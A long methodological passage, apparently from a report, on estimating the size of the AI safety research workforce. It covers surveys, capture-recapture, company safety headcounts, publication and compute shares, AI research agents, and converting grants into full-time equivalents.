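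Another question asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3% chose the highest answer, which described the subject as a particular interest of theirs. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025), Katja Grace treats 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents whose professional focus is existential risk from AI. That share of the whole sampling frame would be about 2,060 authors. The limit holds only for that narrow definition, because someone who studies robustness or bias may have no special interest in smarter-than-human machines.

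O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) could find no existing list of AI researchers to survey for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, so they built one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. They collected 43,325 articles by 165,226 authors from four AI-related categories, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 of these authors in the summer of 2024. Their list is much broader than AI Impacts', since it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

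When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, 3% of respondents named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. Multiplying 3% by 165,226, which gives about 5,000 researchers, would not measure the safety workforce, because a person can fear extinction and work on medical imaging, or test models for dangerous abilities and worry most about misinformation.

The two teams give different response rates for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Of the people invited, 5.3% finished it, and the analysis used answers from 4.3%. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey. About 14% of the people AI Impacts contacted finished its survey, so its response rate is higher by any of these measures.

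### Who replies

A low response rate distorts a count of safety researchers only if they are more or less likely to reply than the other people invited. AI Impacts thinks they are probably more likely to reply, since many know about the survey and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of the 20,000 authors work on safety. If 30% of them reply, but only 14.2% of everyone else does, safety researchers make up 10% of the respondents. The organisers would estimate 2,000 safety researchers, twice the true number, even though the overall response rate is still 15%.

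AI Impacts tried to limit this problem by paying respondents and not mentioning risk in the invitation. It also looked up details of people who did not reply. Women were 66% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and people who had studied for their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a figure of 69% for people with more than 1,000 citations. An analyst can correct for such gaps by giving more weight to the groups that replied less, but doing this for safety researchers requires already knowing how many of them are in the sampling frame.

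Recruitment can also determine what share of a survey's respondents are AI safety researchers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 replies. AI safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, but most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that Field had contacted separately. The share might have been much higher if he had contacted two fellowships. The percentages he published for respondents' careers also fit 86 answers better than 111, which would make the safety group eight people.

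Field asked respondents to pick one description of their current work from options that included academic researcher in AI, industry engineer or researcher, and AI safety researcher or professional. A professor who studies interpretability could choose either the first or the last. A third of respondents had never heard of the AI alignment problem or had only heard the name, so some people whose work fits a broad definition of safety would never describe it that way.

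A better question would define AI safety research and ask respondents what share of their working time they spent on it in the past year. AI Impacts already has a definition and a sampling frame. If 5% of 2,778 respondents said they did such research, the estimate would be 1,000 authors, with a sampling error of about 160 either way. The answers about working time would also make it possible to convert this count into FTEs. The main remaining uncertainty would be whether the people who replied were typical of those invited.

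### Surveys of the alignment community

Surveys aimed at safety researchers usually recruit through the community's own websites. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response.

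Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and most respondents were under 30. Only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more, while 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The respondents who named their employers included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. None named Google DeepMind, although it has one of the larger safety teams on McAleese's lists.

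These results describe forum readers who call themselves alignment researchers and had 15 minutes for the survey. They may represent newcomers fairly well, but they are a weaker guide to academics who publish on safety and never visit the forums. More publicity on the same two websites would not reach those academics.

Some surveys use an even looser idea of who belongs. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* invited forum readers to vote on questions that a panel of 15 "alignment researchers" had already answered. The panel included the blogger Scott Alexander and Jeff Sebo of New York University, and a count of technical researchers would probably include neither. *Fill out this census* was open to anyone interested in working on catastrophic risks from AI, including people in operations. It is a sign-up form for people who want employers to find them, and it lacks the means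 a real census would need to identify who had not filled it in.

The large surveys of effective altruists have the same limitation. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that respondents gave AI risks and global health the highest priority. Many people who put AI risks first work in other fields, and some donate money instead of working on the problem.

Self-reports can also overstate the amount of labour in a field. In a comment on *How are resources in EA allocated across issues*, a reader suggested roughly halving the estimate of labour in community building, because many people who named it as their cause were volunteers who ran local groups part-time. The reader thought this was mostly a problem for community building, but it could also arise in AI safety, where students and people between jobs often do research in their spare time.

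### Scaling up a survey that has no frame

The organisers of a survey without a sampling frame can still estimate the size of a community if they work out what fraction of it they reached. David Moss tried this for effective altruism in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* by comparing the number of respondents from each of several groups with the size of that group.

| Group | Took the survey | Size of group | Share reached |
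|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People who answered a poll on a shared staff Slack | 11 | 28 | 39% |
| Active users of the EA Forum | 613 | 1,522 | 40% |
| Regular attendees of local groups | 907 | 2,124 | 43% |
| Members of Giving What We Can | 843 | 4,400 | 19% |

The last row uses the 2018 survey. Giving What We Can asks its members to pledge part of their income to charity, and Moss excluded it because many people who take the pledge have little to do with the community. The other three rows suggested a reach of about 40%. In the survey, 926 respondents described their engagement as considerable or high, so he estimated a total of 926 ÷ 0.4 = 2,315 such people.

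With the 19% figure, the same 926 respondents would imply a total of about 4,870. Moss also had no benchmark for people who were only moderately engaged. If the survey reached 30% of them, the community had about 4,760 members who were at least moderately engaged, and if it reached 10%, it had about 9,650. His central estimate was 6,500.

The 2021 figure of 450 people working on AI safety, among about 2,000 highly engaged members of effective altruism, may have come from applying a survey share to an estimated total. If so, it is only as reliable as that total. The same share of 4,870 people would be about 1,100.

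If a survey of alignment researchers had 125 respondents, including 10 of the 50 technical staff at one organisation, this method would give a reach of 20% and an estimate of 625 researchers. The estimate assumes that the organisation is typical, but staff who read the forums every day are much easier to reach than members of a university research group.

### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 40% of the fish. Capture–recapture applies this reasoning to lists of people. The usual version for two lists is Chapman's formula:

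N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the numbers of people on the two lists, and m is the number on both. The 1s added in the formula reduce a bias that appears when few people are on both lists.

Take two invented lists, one of 600 AI safety researchers and one of 500, with 200 names in common.

N = (601 × 501) ÷ 201 − 1 ≈ 1,497

The lists contain 900 different people between them, so the formula implies that about 600 more appear on neither. The usual 95% interval is about 1,370 to 1,630. It allows only for chance, and the estimate also rests on four assumptions:

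- **Closed population.** Nobody enters or leaves the field between the dates of the two lists. If people do both, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high for either date.
- **Correct matching.** The analyst recognises everyone who is on both lists. Missing 50 of the 200 matches would raise the estimate to about 1,990, so the problems with author names also affect this method.
- **Equal chance of listing.** Everyone in the field is equally likely to appear on a given list.
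- **Independent lists.** Being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other.

Both lists must also contain only people who belong to the field. An office manager on a staff list will never appear on a list of safety paper authors, so including support staff pushes the estimate up.

AI safety would most obviously violate the assumption that everyone has an equal chance of being listed, because well-known researchers appear on almost every list. Suppose the field has 1,500 people, of whom 300 are prominent. Two lists each include 90% of the prominent people, and they include 330 and 230 of the other 1,200.

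| | On the first list | On the second list | On both | Estimate | True number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prominent researchers | 270 | 270 | 243 | 300 | 300 |
| Everyone else | 330 | 230 | 63 | 1,194 | 1,200 |
| Both groups together | 600 | 500 | 306 | 980 | 1,500 |

The lists are as long as before, but the estimate for the whole field is now a third too low. Prominent people account for most of the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. Estimating each group separately and adding the results fixes this here, but only because the example specifies who is prominent. A real analyst would have to use a rough substitute for prominence, such as citations or years in the field.

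Two lists can also overlap less than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too high. For example, few people will be on both lists if one covers company staff and the other covers university researchers. With an overlap of 100 instead of 200, the two lists would imply about 2,980 people. A third list helps because an analyst can then estimate how strongly each pair is related, but the analyst still can't detect a bias that all three share.

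### Respondent-driven sampling

When no usable lists exist, researchers can ask members of a group to recruit each other. Douglas Heckathorn introduced this method, called respondent-driven sampling, in 1997 for studies of people who inject drugs. Researchers give each of a few initial participants a small number of coupons to pass on to others in the group. The limit on coupons stops anyone with hundreds of friends from dominating the sample. Researchers pay people for taking part and for recruiting. They ask how many members of the group each participant knows, and give less weight to well-connected people, who are more likely to receive a coupon. In *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2012), McCreesh and colleagues tested the method in rural Uganda, where they already had data on all 2,402 male household heads in the study area, and recruited 927 of these men. The sample was broadly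 representative but had too few younger and wealthier men, and the standard adjustments brought only 31–37% of the estimates closer to the truth. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 50–74% of the time.

The basic method estimates what a group is like, so estimating its size takes another step. If 20% of a sample of safety researchers had completed a training programme with 500 graduates still in the field, the field would have about 2,500 people. Moss used the same reasoning with a weaker sample. Recruitment chains might never reach parts of the field that have few links to the starting participants. In Roytburg and Miller's data, most co-author links stayed within either safety or ethics, so a study that defines the field broadly would need starting participants from both.

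### Network scale-up

Network scale-up estimates the size of a group without having to find its members. Researchers ask a sample of the wider population how many people they know in total and how many of those belong to the group. If 500 AI researchers know an average of 200 colleagues each, and 2,000 of those 100,000 acquaintances work on safety, the method estimates that about 2% of AI researchers work on safety, or 2,000 people in a research population of 100,000. The estimate is too low if respondents don't know what their acquaintances work on, or if safety researchers know fewer people in the rest of AI. Researchers have tested the method on groups whose size they already know. *Two Interpretations of Reports of Knowledge of Subpopulation Sizes* (Killworth et al., 2003) reports that people said they knew too many members of small groups and too few members of large ones, relative to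 the groups' sizes. AI safety is a small part of AI research, so this error would tend to make the estimate too high. The method also needs a total for all AI researchers, and the two author frames above differ by a factor of eight.

### Which lists could work for AI safety

Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture, respondent-driven or network scale-up estimate for AI safety researchers. The 2022 count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, contains one small overlap between lists. In a footnote, McAleese mentions about 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" and says that about eight of these researchers were at none of the other organisations he had listed. His non-technical organisations had 76 FTEs in total. If the other 37 people all worked at those organisations, Chapman's capture–recapture formula gives a total of about 92, compared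 with 84 from adding the eight to 76. This is only an illustration, because 76 is an estimate of working time, not a list of names. The true figure would probably be higher, because people with public profiles are also easier to find on staff pages.

A proper attempt could start from three kinds of list.

| List | People it tends to miss | Main problem for capture–recapture |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of safety papers at leading conferences | Governance researchers and people whose employers keep results internal | Six years of papers include people who have left |
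| Staff of AI safety organisations | University researchers and independents | Staff pages favour senior people and include support staff |
| Graduates of training programmes | Senior researchers who never needed one | Some graduates leave, and many of the rest join listed organisations |

Staff lists and lists of programme graduates would be the worst pair to use. Training programmes exist partly to supply staff to the listed organisations, so the overlap would be large and the estimate too low. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought its list was missing dozens of organisations doing some safety work. Graduates who had joined the better-known organisations would make that gap look smaller than it is.

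Conference authors and organisation staff are a better pair of lists for technical research. Prominent people would appear on both, which lowers the estimate. Academics would probably raise it, because they publish at conferences more often than organisation staff do but would almost never be on a staff list. Former researchers among the authors would raise it too. Restricting both lists to technical researchers active in the same year would remove some of these errors, and readers could judge the rest by comparing results for senior and junior people.

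None of the three lists would include an engineer at an AI company who has never published at a conference or joined a training programme. Capture–recapture can estimate how many people the lists missed by chance, but not how many could never have been on them.

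## Safety staff inside AI companies

Safety engineers and researchers inside AI companies may be the largest group missing from the usual counts of safety workers. The 2025 organisation list gives Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a combined 85 technical FTEs. Anthropic alone now has more than 5,000 employees (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). If 5% of them worked on safety, that would be 250 people, about three times the list's figure for all three companies.

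No leading company appears to publish a regular count of its safety staff, so outsiders have had to estimate the number themselves.

### Olson's tally

The best-known estimate comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the staffing figures behind this a rough estimate. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together have about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

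OpenAI accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap between this tally and the organisation list. The tally counts 200 safety staff at OpenAI, about 13 times the list's 15, and 170 at the other two companies combined, about 2.4 times the list's 70. Hiring between the two counts could explain some of the gap, but a difference in definitions is more likely, because OpenAI would otherwise have had to add about 185 safety staff in about a year.

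Replacing the list's 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the list's technical total by 48%, from 604 to 892. The new total mixes headcounts with full-time equivalents and probably includes some non-technical staff, so it only shows how much the total depends on the company figures. According to Mentat, Olson did not disclose a counting method or define a safety role, so nobody else can repeat the count.

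### Which jobs count

Mentat points out that alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how it fails. Trust-and-safety staff find and block people who misuse the product, such as fraudsters. Companies also employ safeguards engineers, who build the filters that stop a model from answering dangerous requests.

An invented company with 2,000 employees shows how much the choice matters.

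| Group | People | FTEs on safety | Headcount if the count stops here |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Red-teaming and tests for dangerous abilities | 25 | 25 | 55 |
| Safeguards engineering | 35 | 35 | 90 |
| Trust and safety | 70 | 70 | 160 |
| Safety policy | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| Model trainers who spend a quarter of their time on safety | 80 | 20 | 260 |

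The headcount could be anywhere from 30 to 260, or 1.5% to 13% of the company. The six groups total 200 full-time equivalents. McAleese's figures for dedicated teams are closest to the first row, while Olson's figure for OpenAI probably includes several of the later rows.

This would also explain how OpenAI could have 200 safety staff after so many had left. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. Only some safety staff study the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A company can lose half of its AGI safety staff and still expand its safety workforce by hiring people to build filters and investigate abuse.

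People who care mainly about extinction risk would want the first two rows and perhaps part of the third. A regulator worried about fraud or self-harm might care most about the fourth. Companies could satisfy both by publishing a figure for each row.

### A share of which total?

Olson's 3.4% also depends on how many other people the companies employ, and that number has grown very quickly. According to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic is now about 17 times as large as it was at the end of 2023. A safety team of 30 at that time would have needed to grow to about 500 to remain a tenth of the company.

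Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, nearly double its March headcount. OpenAI's 200 safety staff would have been a little under 5% of the company in March. If the company reached its target and still had 200 safety staff, their share would fall to 2.5%.

Many of the new employees work in sales. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Sales staff could make up a smaller share of existing employees. Hiring a salesperson lowers the percentage of employees who work on safety as much as hiring an engineer to train larger models does, but only the engineer's work affects whether safety research is keeping up.

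Safety's share of research and engineering staff would be more useful than its share of all employees. If half of the 11,000 employees in Olson's tally worked in research and engineering, including all 373 safety staff, that share would be 6.8%, compared with 3.4% of all employees.

### Teams that change name or disappear

Team names and staff pages are among the few things outsiders can check, but companies reorganise often. OpenAI has publicly done so several times. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In February 2026 the newsletter Memorandum relayed a report by the technology site Platformer that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment group. *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*, a hostile commentary by Intelligibberish, quotes and mocks OpenAI's description of the change as a "routine reorganization".

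In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving at the same time. Reports differed on who would replace him, which made even the basic structure hard to follow from outside. Stan wrote that Saachi Jain would run safety systems until the company found a permanent replacement, while *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) described the executive in charge of both research and safety as the replacement.

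When a company disbands a safety team, the team's work may stop, or much of it may continue. Suppose a company dissolves a 20-person safety team. Eight people resign, and the other 12 join product research groups, where they spend half their time on safety.

- A count of people on safety teams falls by 20.
- A count of people who do any safety research falls by eight.
- The number of FTEs falls by 14, because the 12 who remain supply only six.

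News coverage would probably describe the first of these. A rise in safety headcount can be just as misleading. If the company moved 100 fraud investigators into a department called "Safety", the count would grow by 100 without any new work being done.

News reports also record departures from safety teams but rarely arrivals. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described several people publicly leaving OpenAI and Anthropic in one week of February. Reporters also use the "safety" label loosely. Memorandum's list of that month's "safety-related departures" included the head of Anthropic's safeguards research, but also an OpenAI researcher who objected to the company's advertising plans and a vice president of product policy whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed. A count of technical safety researchers might include only the first of these three.

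### Work that serves both safety and products

Heidecke's work at OpenAI covered model alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities and rule-based reward systems, according to Stan. A rule-based reward system scores a model's answers against written rules during training. Developers can use it to train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. They can also use it to reduce refusals of harmless requests, which makes the model more pleasant to use and easier to sell.

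If ten people work on such a system, someone counting safety staff could reasonably record ten FTEs, none, or something in between. One possible test is to count only work the company would not pay for if nobody worried about harm. This would exclude much reliability research and some work that later proves important for safety.

The choice affects large teams, because training a model to follow instructions is central to making a commercial chatbot, and many of the people who do it could accurately describe their work as alignment. Interpretability has less of this problem for now, but that would change if engineers began routinely using its tools to fix bugs in products.

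### What the companies publish

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, measured how much of three AI companies' published research was about safety, rather than using job titles. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke then used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's results to show how the safety share changed over time.

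Anthropic's share fell in what Finke called a "very robust downwards trend". OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. This surprised Finke, whose friends mostly believed Anthropic put the largest share of its resources into safety. Finke concluded that someone who looked only at recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

The samples are small for such a comparison. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year. If half of a company's research were about safety, the safety share of 17 posts could range by chance from about 30% to 70%, at the 90% confidence level Finke uses. Fitting a curve across several years reduces this uncertainty, but the companies' confidence intervals still overlapped or nearly did.

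A reader then found a more serious problem: Finke's program had not searched the separate alignment site where Anthropic publishes many safety posts that appear nowhere else. Suppose a company publishes 20 posts on its main research page in a year, eight of them about safety, and another 15 safety posts on a separate site. The safety share is 40% on the main page but 66% across both sites. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing to the second site, its measured share would fall even if its research had not changed. Finke accepted the point and planned a second version. Finke had also suggested that Anthropic's product side might simply have become more vocal.

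Google DeepMind's figures have a different bias because its index lists papers, including many on science unrelated to chatbots, whereas the other two companies present a smaller selection of results on a blog. Another reader argued that the extra science papers lower DeepMind's safety share without showing how it divides its work on its most capable models.

The same reader thought no one could answer Finke's question from public data, because companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. If a company had 100 projects, ten of them on safety, and published eight of the safety projects and nine of the others, safety would make up 47% of its publications but only 10% of its research. Secrecy can also hide safety work. Finke reports hearing from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that they found it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

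Finke suggested using preprints and weighting each by its number of authors. This would better reflect staff effort but would still omit work the companies don't publish. The larger bias is probably that companies publish capabilities research selectively. Publication shares are therefore likely to overstate safety's share of company research, and they cannot be converted into a headcount.

### Computing power as a measure

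Anthropic has released one internal figure that does not depend on publications, an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power, or compute, for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that companies report how they divide their compute. Anthropic argued that compute is among the easiest inputs to verify (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

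Compute is a poor substitute for a headcount, because some kinds of research need much more of it than others.

| Compute used by a safety researcher, compared with other researchers | Safety's share of research staff if it uses 6% of compute |
|---|---:|
| One third as much | 16% |
| The same | 6% |
| Twice as much | 3% |

The figure also covers only one week, and a single large training run could change it a lot. It is still better evidence than a publication share because it includes unpublished research.

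Logs of computing jobs could show how many people at an AI company run safety experiments, but someone would have to decide which jobs count as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job with its user and chip hours, and it suggests rules for separating capabilities research from other research. Dean and Larsen designed the log to verify a slowdown in AI development, however, and they warn that their basic method would not withstand a company trying hard to cheat.

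### Why companies might want a large number

A company decides whom to count as safety staff, and it can gain from appearing to have many. Lazzaro (2024) reported that distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. On the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic also presents its legal structure to investors as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to "make safety something on which AI companies compete".

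If companies do compete on safety, staff numbers are an easy way to do it, because a company can raise them by relabelling existing employees. But investors also reward companies for having few employees. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue of $6.6 million per employee impressed some investors. Hiring researchers who bring in no revenue would lower that figure, which gives a company a reason to relabel existing staff as safety staff instead of hiring more.

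A safety headcount in a securities filing would be more credible than one in an interview, because companies can face legal liability for false statements to investors. The filing would still need to define who counts as safety staff.

### The case for spreading safety across teams

Companies can reasonably object that all of these counts miss safety work done outside specialist teams. Decisions about training data, model behaviour, product design and security can all affect a system's safety, and different teams make them. A separate safety department might find a problem only after other engineers had spent months building around it. On this view, OpenAI's decision to put safety and research under one leader could give safety staff more influence, and a small specialist team would be a sign that other teams do the safety work.

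The argument was probably most convincing when the companies were small. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reports, so almost the whole company might have counted. Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An engineer hired to build a sales tool may spend very little time on safety.

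Outsiders cannot test the claim without data on working hours. If 2,000 technical employees each spent 5% of their time on safety, they would together supply 100 FTEs, a large safety effort by the standards of the organisation list. Yet the OECD's minimum of 0.1 FTE would exclude all of them. It seems doubtful that their scattered hours would achieve as much as 100 full-time specialists on research that needs months of concentration.

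Some critics would not count even the specialists as safety staff. One commenter on Finke's analysis argued that none of these companies did any safety work that could prevent human extinction. The count would be zero by that standard, but would include nearly everyone the companies employ by their own broadest standard.

An anonymous time survey would narrow the range of estimates considerably. Each company could ask technical staff what share of the past month they spent on each kind of safety work, and an outside auditor could check a sample of the answers against project records. The results would include people who continued a team's research after it was dissolved.

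### AI agents as research labour

Even a perfect count of safety staff would now miss the research done by AI agents. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

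Each of those ten failures came with a way to measure progress, which much safety research lacks. The result therefore shows that agents can replace some research time, but not how many researchers a given number of agents is equivalent to.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, agents used in everyday research completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A researcher who hands over ten three-hour tasks a week would get about seven hours of completed work at the March rate and 14 at the October rate, before subtracting the time spent checking it, but would count as one person in the headcount in both months.

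Staff choose which tasks to hand over to agents, so the 46% does not measure the share of research that agents can do. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A safety team that mostly monitors experiments might gain much more from agents than one that builds infrastructure, so two teams of equal size could have quite different capacities.

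The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than the top salary of $450,000 that METR advertised for a research post. OpenAI's costs are presumably below list price, but AI can now take up a large share of a research budget. A non-profit with as many researchers as a company team may be able to afford far less AI.

Researchers and agents also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt for progress in AI software:

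progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

In Greenblatt's model, labour includes both people and AI. Doubling labour while compute stays the same would raise progress by about 46%. If a company kept the same staff, used agents to raise its effective labour by half, and doubled its research compute, progress would rise by 71%. The model describes AI development in general, and safety research may need a different balance, but its results are a reason to report labour and compute together.

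Estimates of how much AI has contributed to faster research at Anthropic differ widely. According to Tadepalli, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. His own calculation, which accounts for Anthropic's growing compute, puts AI's share below half. Outsiders cannot easily judge between the two estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen that evidence were still very unsure how to interpret it.

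## Grants, fellowships and the supply of new researchers

AI companies pay their own safety staff. Much of the rest of the field depends on a few philanthropic funders, whose choices affect which researchers someone counting the field can find. A non-profit with a grant from one of these funders usually has an online staff page and an entry in a grants database. A professor who uses national research council money to supervise three doctoral students on interpretability may appear in the records only as the holder of a machine-learning grant.

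Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of these funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the charitable grant platform Manifund, lists 232 grants from Coefficient in 2025, totaling $409 million. Longview Philanthropy is next with $60 million, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) with $35 million.

Coefficient also funds some of the organisations whose data people use to estimate the field's size. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal names MATS and 80,000 Hours as grantees of her team at Coefficient. Both McAleese's 2025 list, which drew on MATS data, and the 80,000 Hours job board could easily omit a research group with no ties to this network.

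### Who is behind the conference papers

The researchers who counted safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS also compiled a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and searched for those names in each paper's opening pages and acknowledgments. A language model checked whether each match was an author's employer, a body the authors thanked or a passing mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text had a confirmed link to something on their list.

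Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 safety papers (about 5% of the total), the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in eight. A paper counts the same whether it credits a small travel grant or a five-year award.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The 2019 share means little, because reclassifying one paper would have moved it by 11 percentage points. The 2026 figure is more informative, since the search found no link for 804 papers. The researchers estimate they missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the share only to about 17%.

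Most of those 804 papers probably come from universities and companies missing from the list. Organisation counts such as McAleese's start from a similar list, so they probably miss the employers of most people who publish safety research at these conferences. But many of those people may have written only one safety paper, so the undercount would be smaller in working time than in number of people.

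The ranking of organisations depends heavily on how the researchers assigned papers. Google DeepMind has 42 papers if only those led by its staff count, but 107 if one DeepMind co-author is enough. The researchers used a looser standard for training programmes, where a mention in the acknowledgments could be enough to make a programme the lead organisation. This helped put MATS first in the ranking by lead organisation, with 48 papers. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, came second with 46, although the researchers admit they credited it too generously. Counting any affiliation puts the companies ahead, with OpenAI on 74 papers and Anthropic on 51.

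Suppose a doctoral student writes a paper at MATS with a mentor from DeepMind. MATS, DeepMind and the student's university could each reasonably list it as their own. Adding their totals would count it three times.

### From dollars to full-time equivalents

Grant records can provide a rough estimate of research time:

FTEs = grant money for the year ÷ cost of one researcher for a year

The cost per researcher varies a lot, even within one organisation. MATS (2026) offers fellows who stay on after the main programme a stipend of $7,680 a month ($92,160 a year) and $8,000 a month for compute ($96,000 a year). It also runs a residency for researchers who work more independently, which pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year plus benefits (Larkin, 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*). A $10 million budget would cover a year of funding for about 109 fellows on the stipend alone, 53 with compute,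 or 35 residents at the top salary.

The grant total can be just as misleading. Suppose a funder gives a non-profit $3 million for two years, and each researcher there costs $200,000 a year in pay and benefits.

| Adjustment, each added to those above | Money for researchers in one year | FTEs |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $3,000,000 | 15 |
| Spread the grant over two years | $1,500,000 | 7.5 |
| Subtract 20% for rent, administration and support staff | $1,200,000 | 6 |
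| Subtract $450,000 a year for compute | $750,000 | 3.75 |

An analyst who has only the total and the date of the award would get 15, four times the right answer.

A real grant shows the same problem. Manifund reports that Coefficient has awarded Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. At $300,000 per researcher, $35 million a year would pay for about 117 people, but McAleese's 2025 list shows ten technical FTEs at Redwood. Redwood presumably plans to hire and to buy a lot of compute, but the grant appears in the records long before any new researchers do.

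Several grants to one person can also inflate the total. If an independent researcher costs $100,000 a year and receives that amount from each of two funders, the formula gives two FTEs, although the OECD's rules cap each person at one. Regranting can have a similar effect. If BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and makes small grants, passes some of its money from Coefficient to a person changing careers, both grants may appear in the data. Manifund warns that its table may count some money twice for this reason.

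Grant databases also have gaps. Manifund found that Coefficient's public database omitted the Redwood grant and a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution. Coefficient has said it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, more than the $324 million its database shows for its entire AI fund. SFF publishes recommendations rather than payments, and has since lowered its 2026 total and withdrawn one recommendation.

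Measuring AI safety funding also requires deciding which grants are for AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns each of 89 organisations recommended by SFF to one or two causes, based on their websites. This can show roughly how much money went to AI, but not how many of an organisation's staff do research.

Dividing Coefficient's $351 million by $300,000 gives 1,170 FTEs, close to McAleese's 1,100, but the match is a coincidence. McAleese's total includes staff at DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, whose salaries come from companies or taxpayers, while Coefficient's includes money for courses, events and student groups. Bergal's team, which funds most of that work, gave away over $150 million in 2025. If nearly all of that is part of the $351 million, the remaining $200 million would pay for about 670 researchers, before subtracting compute and overheads.

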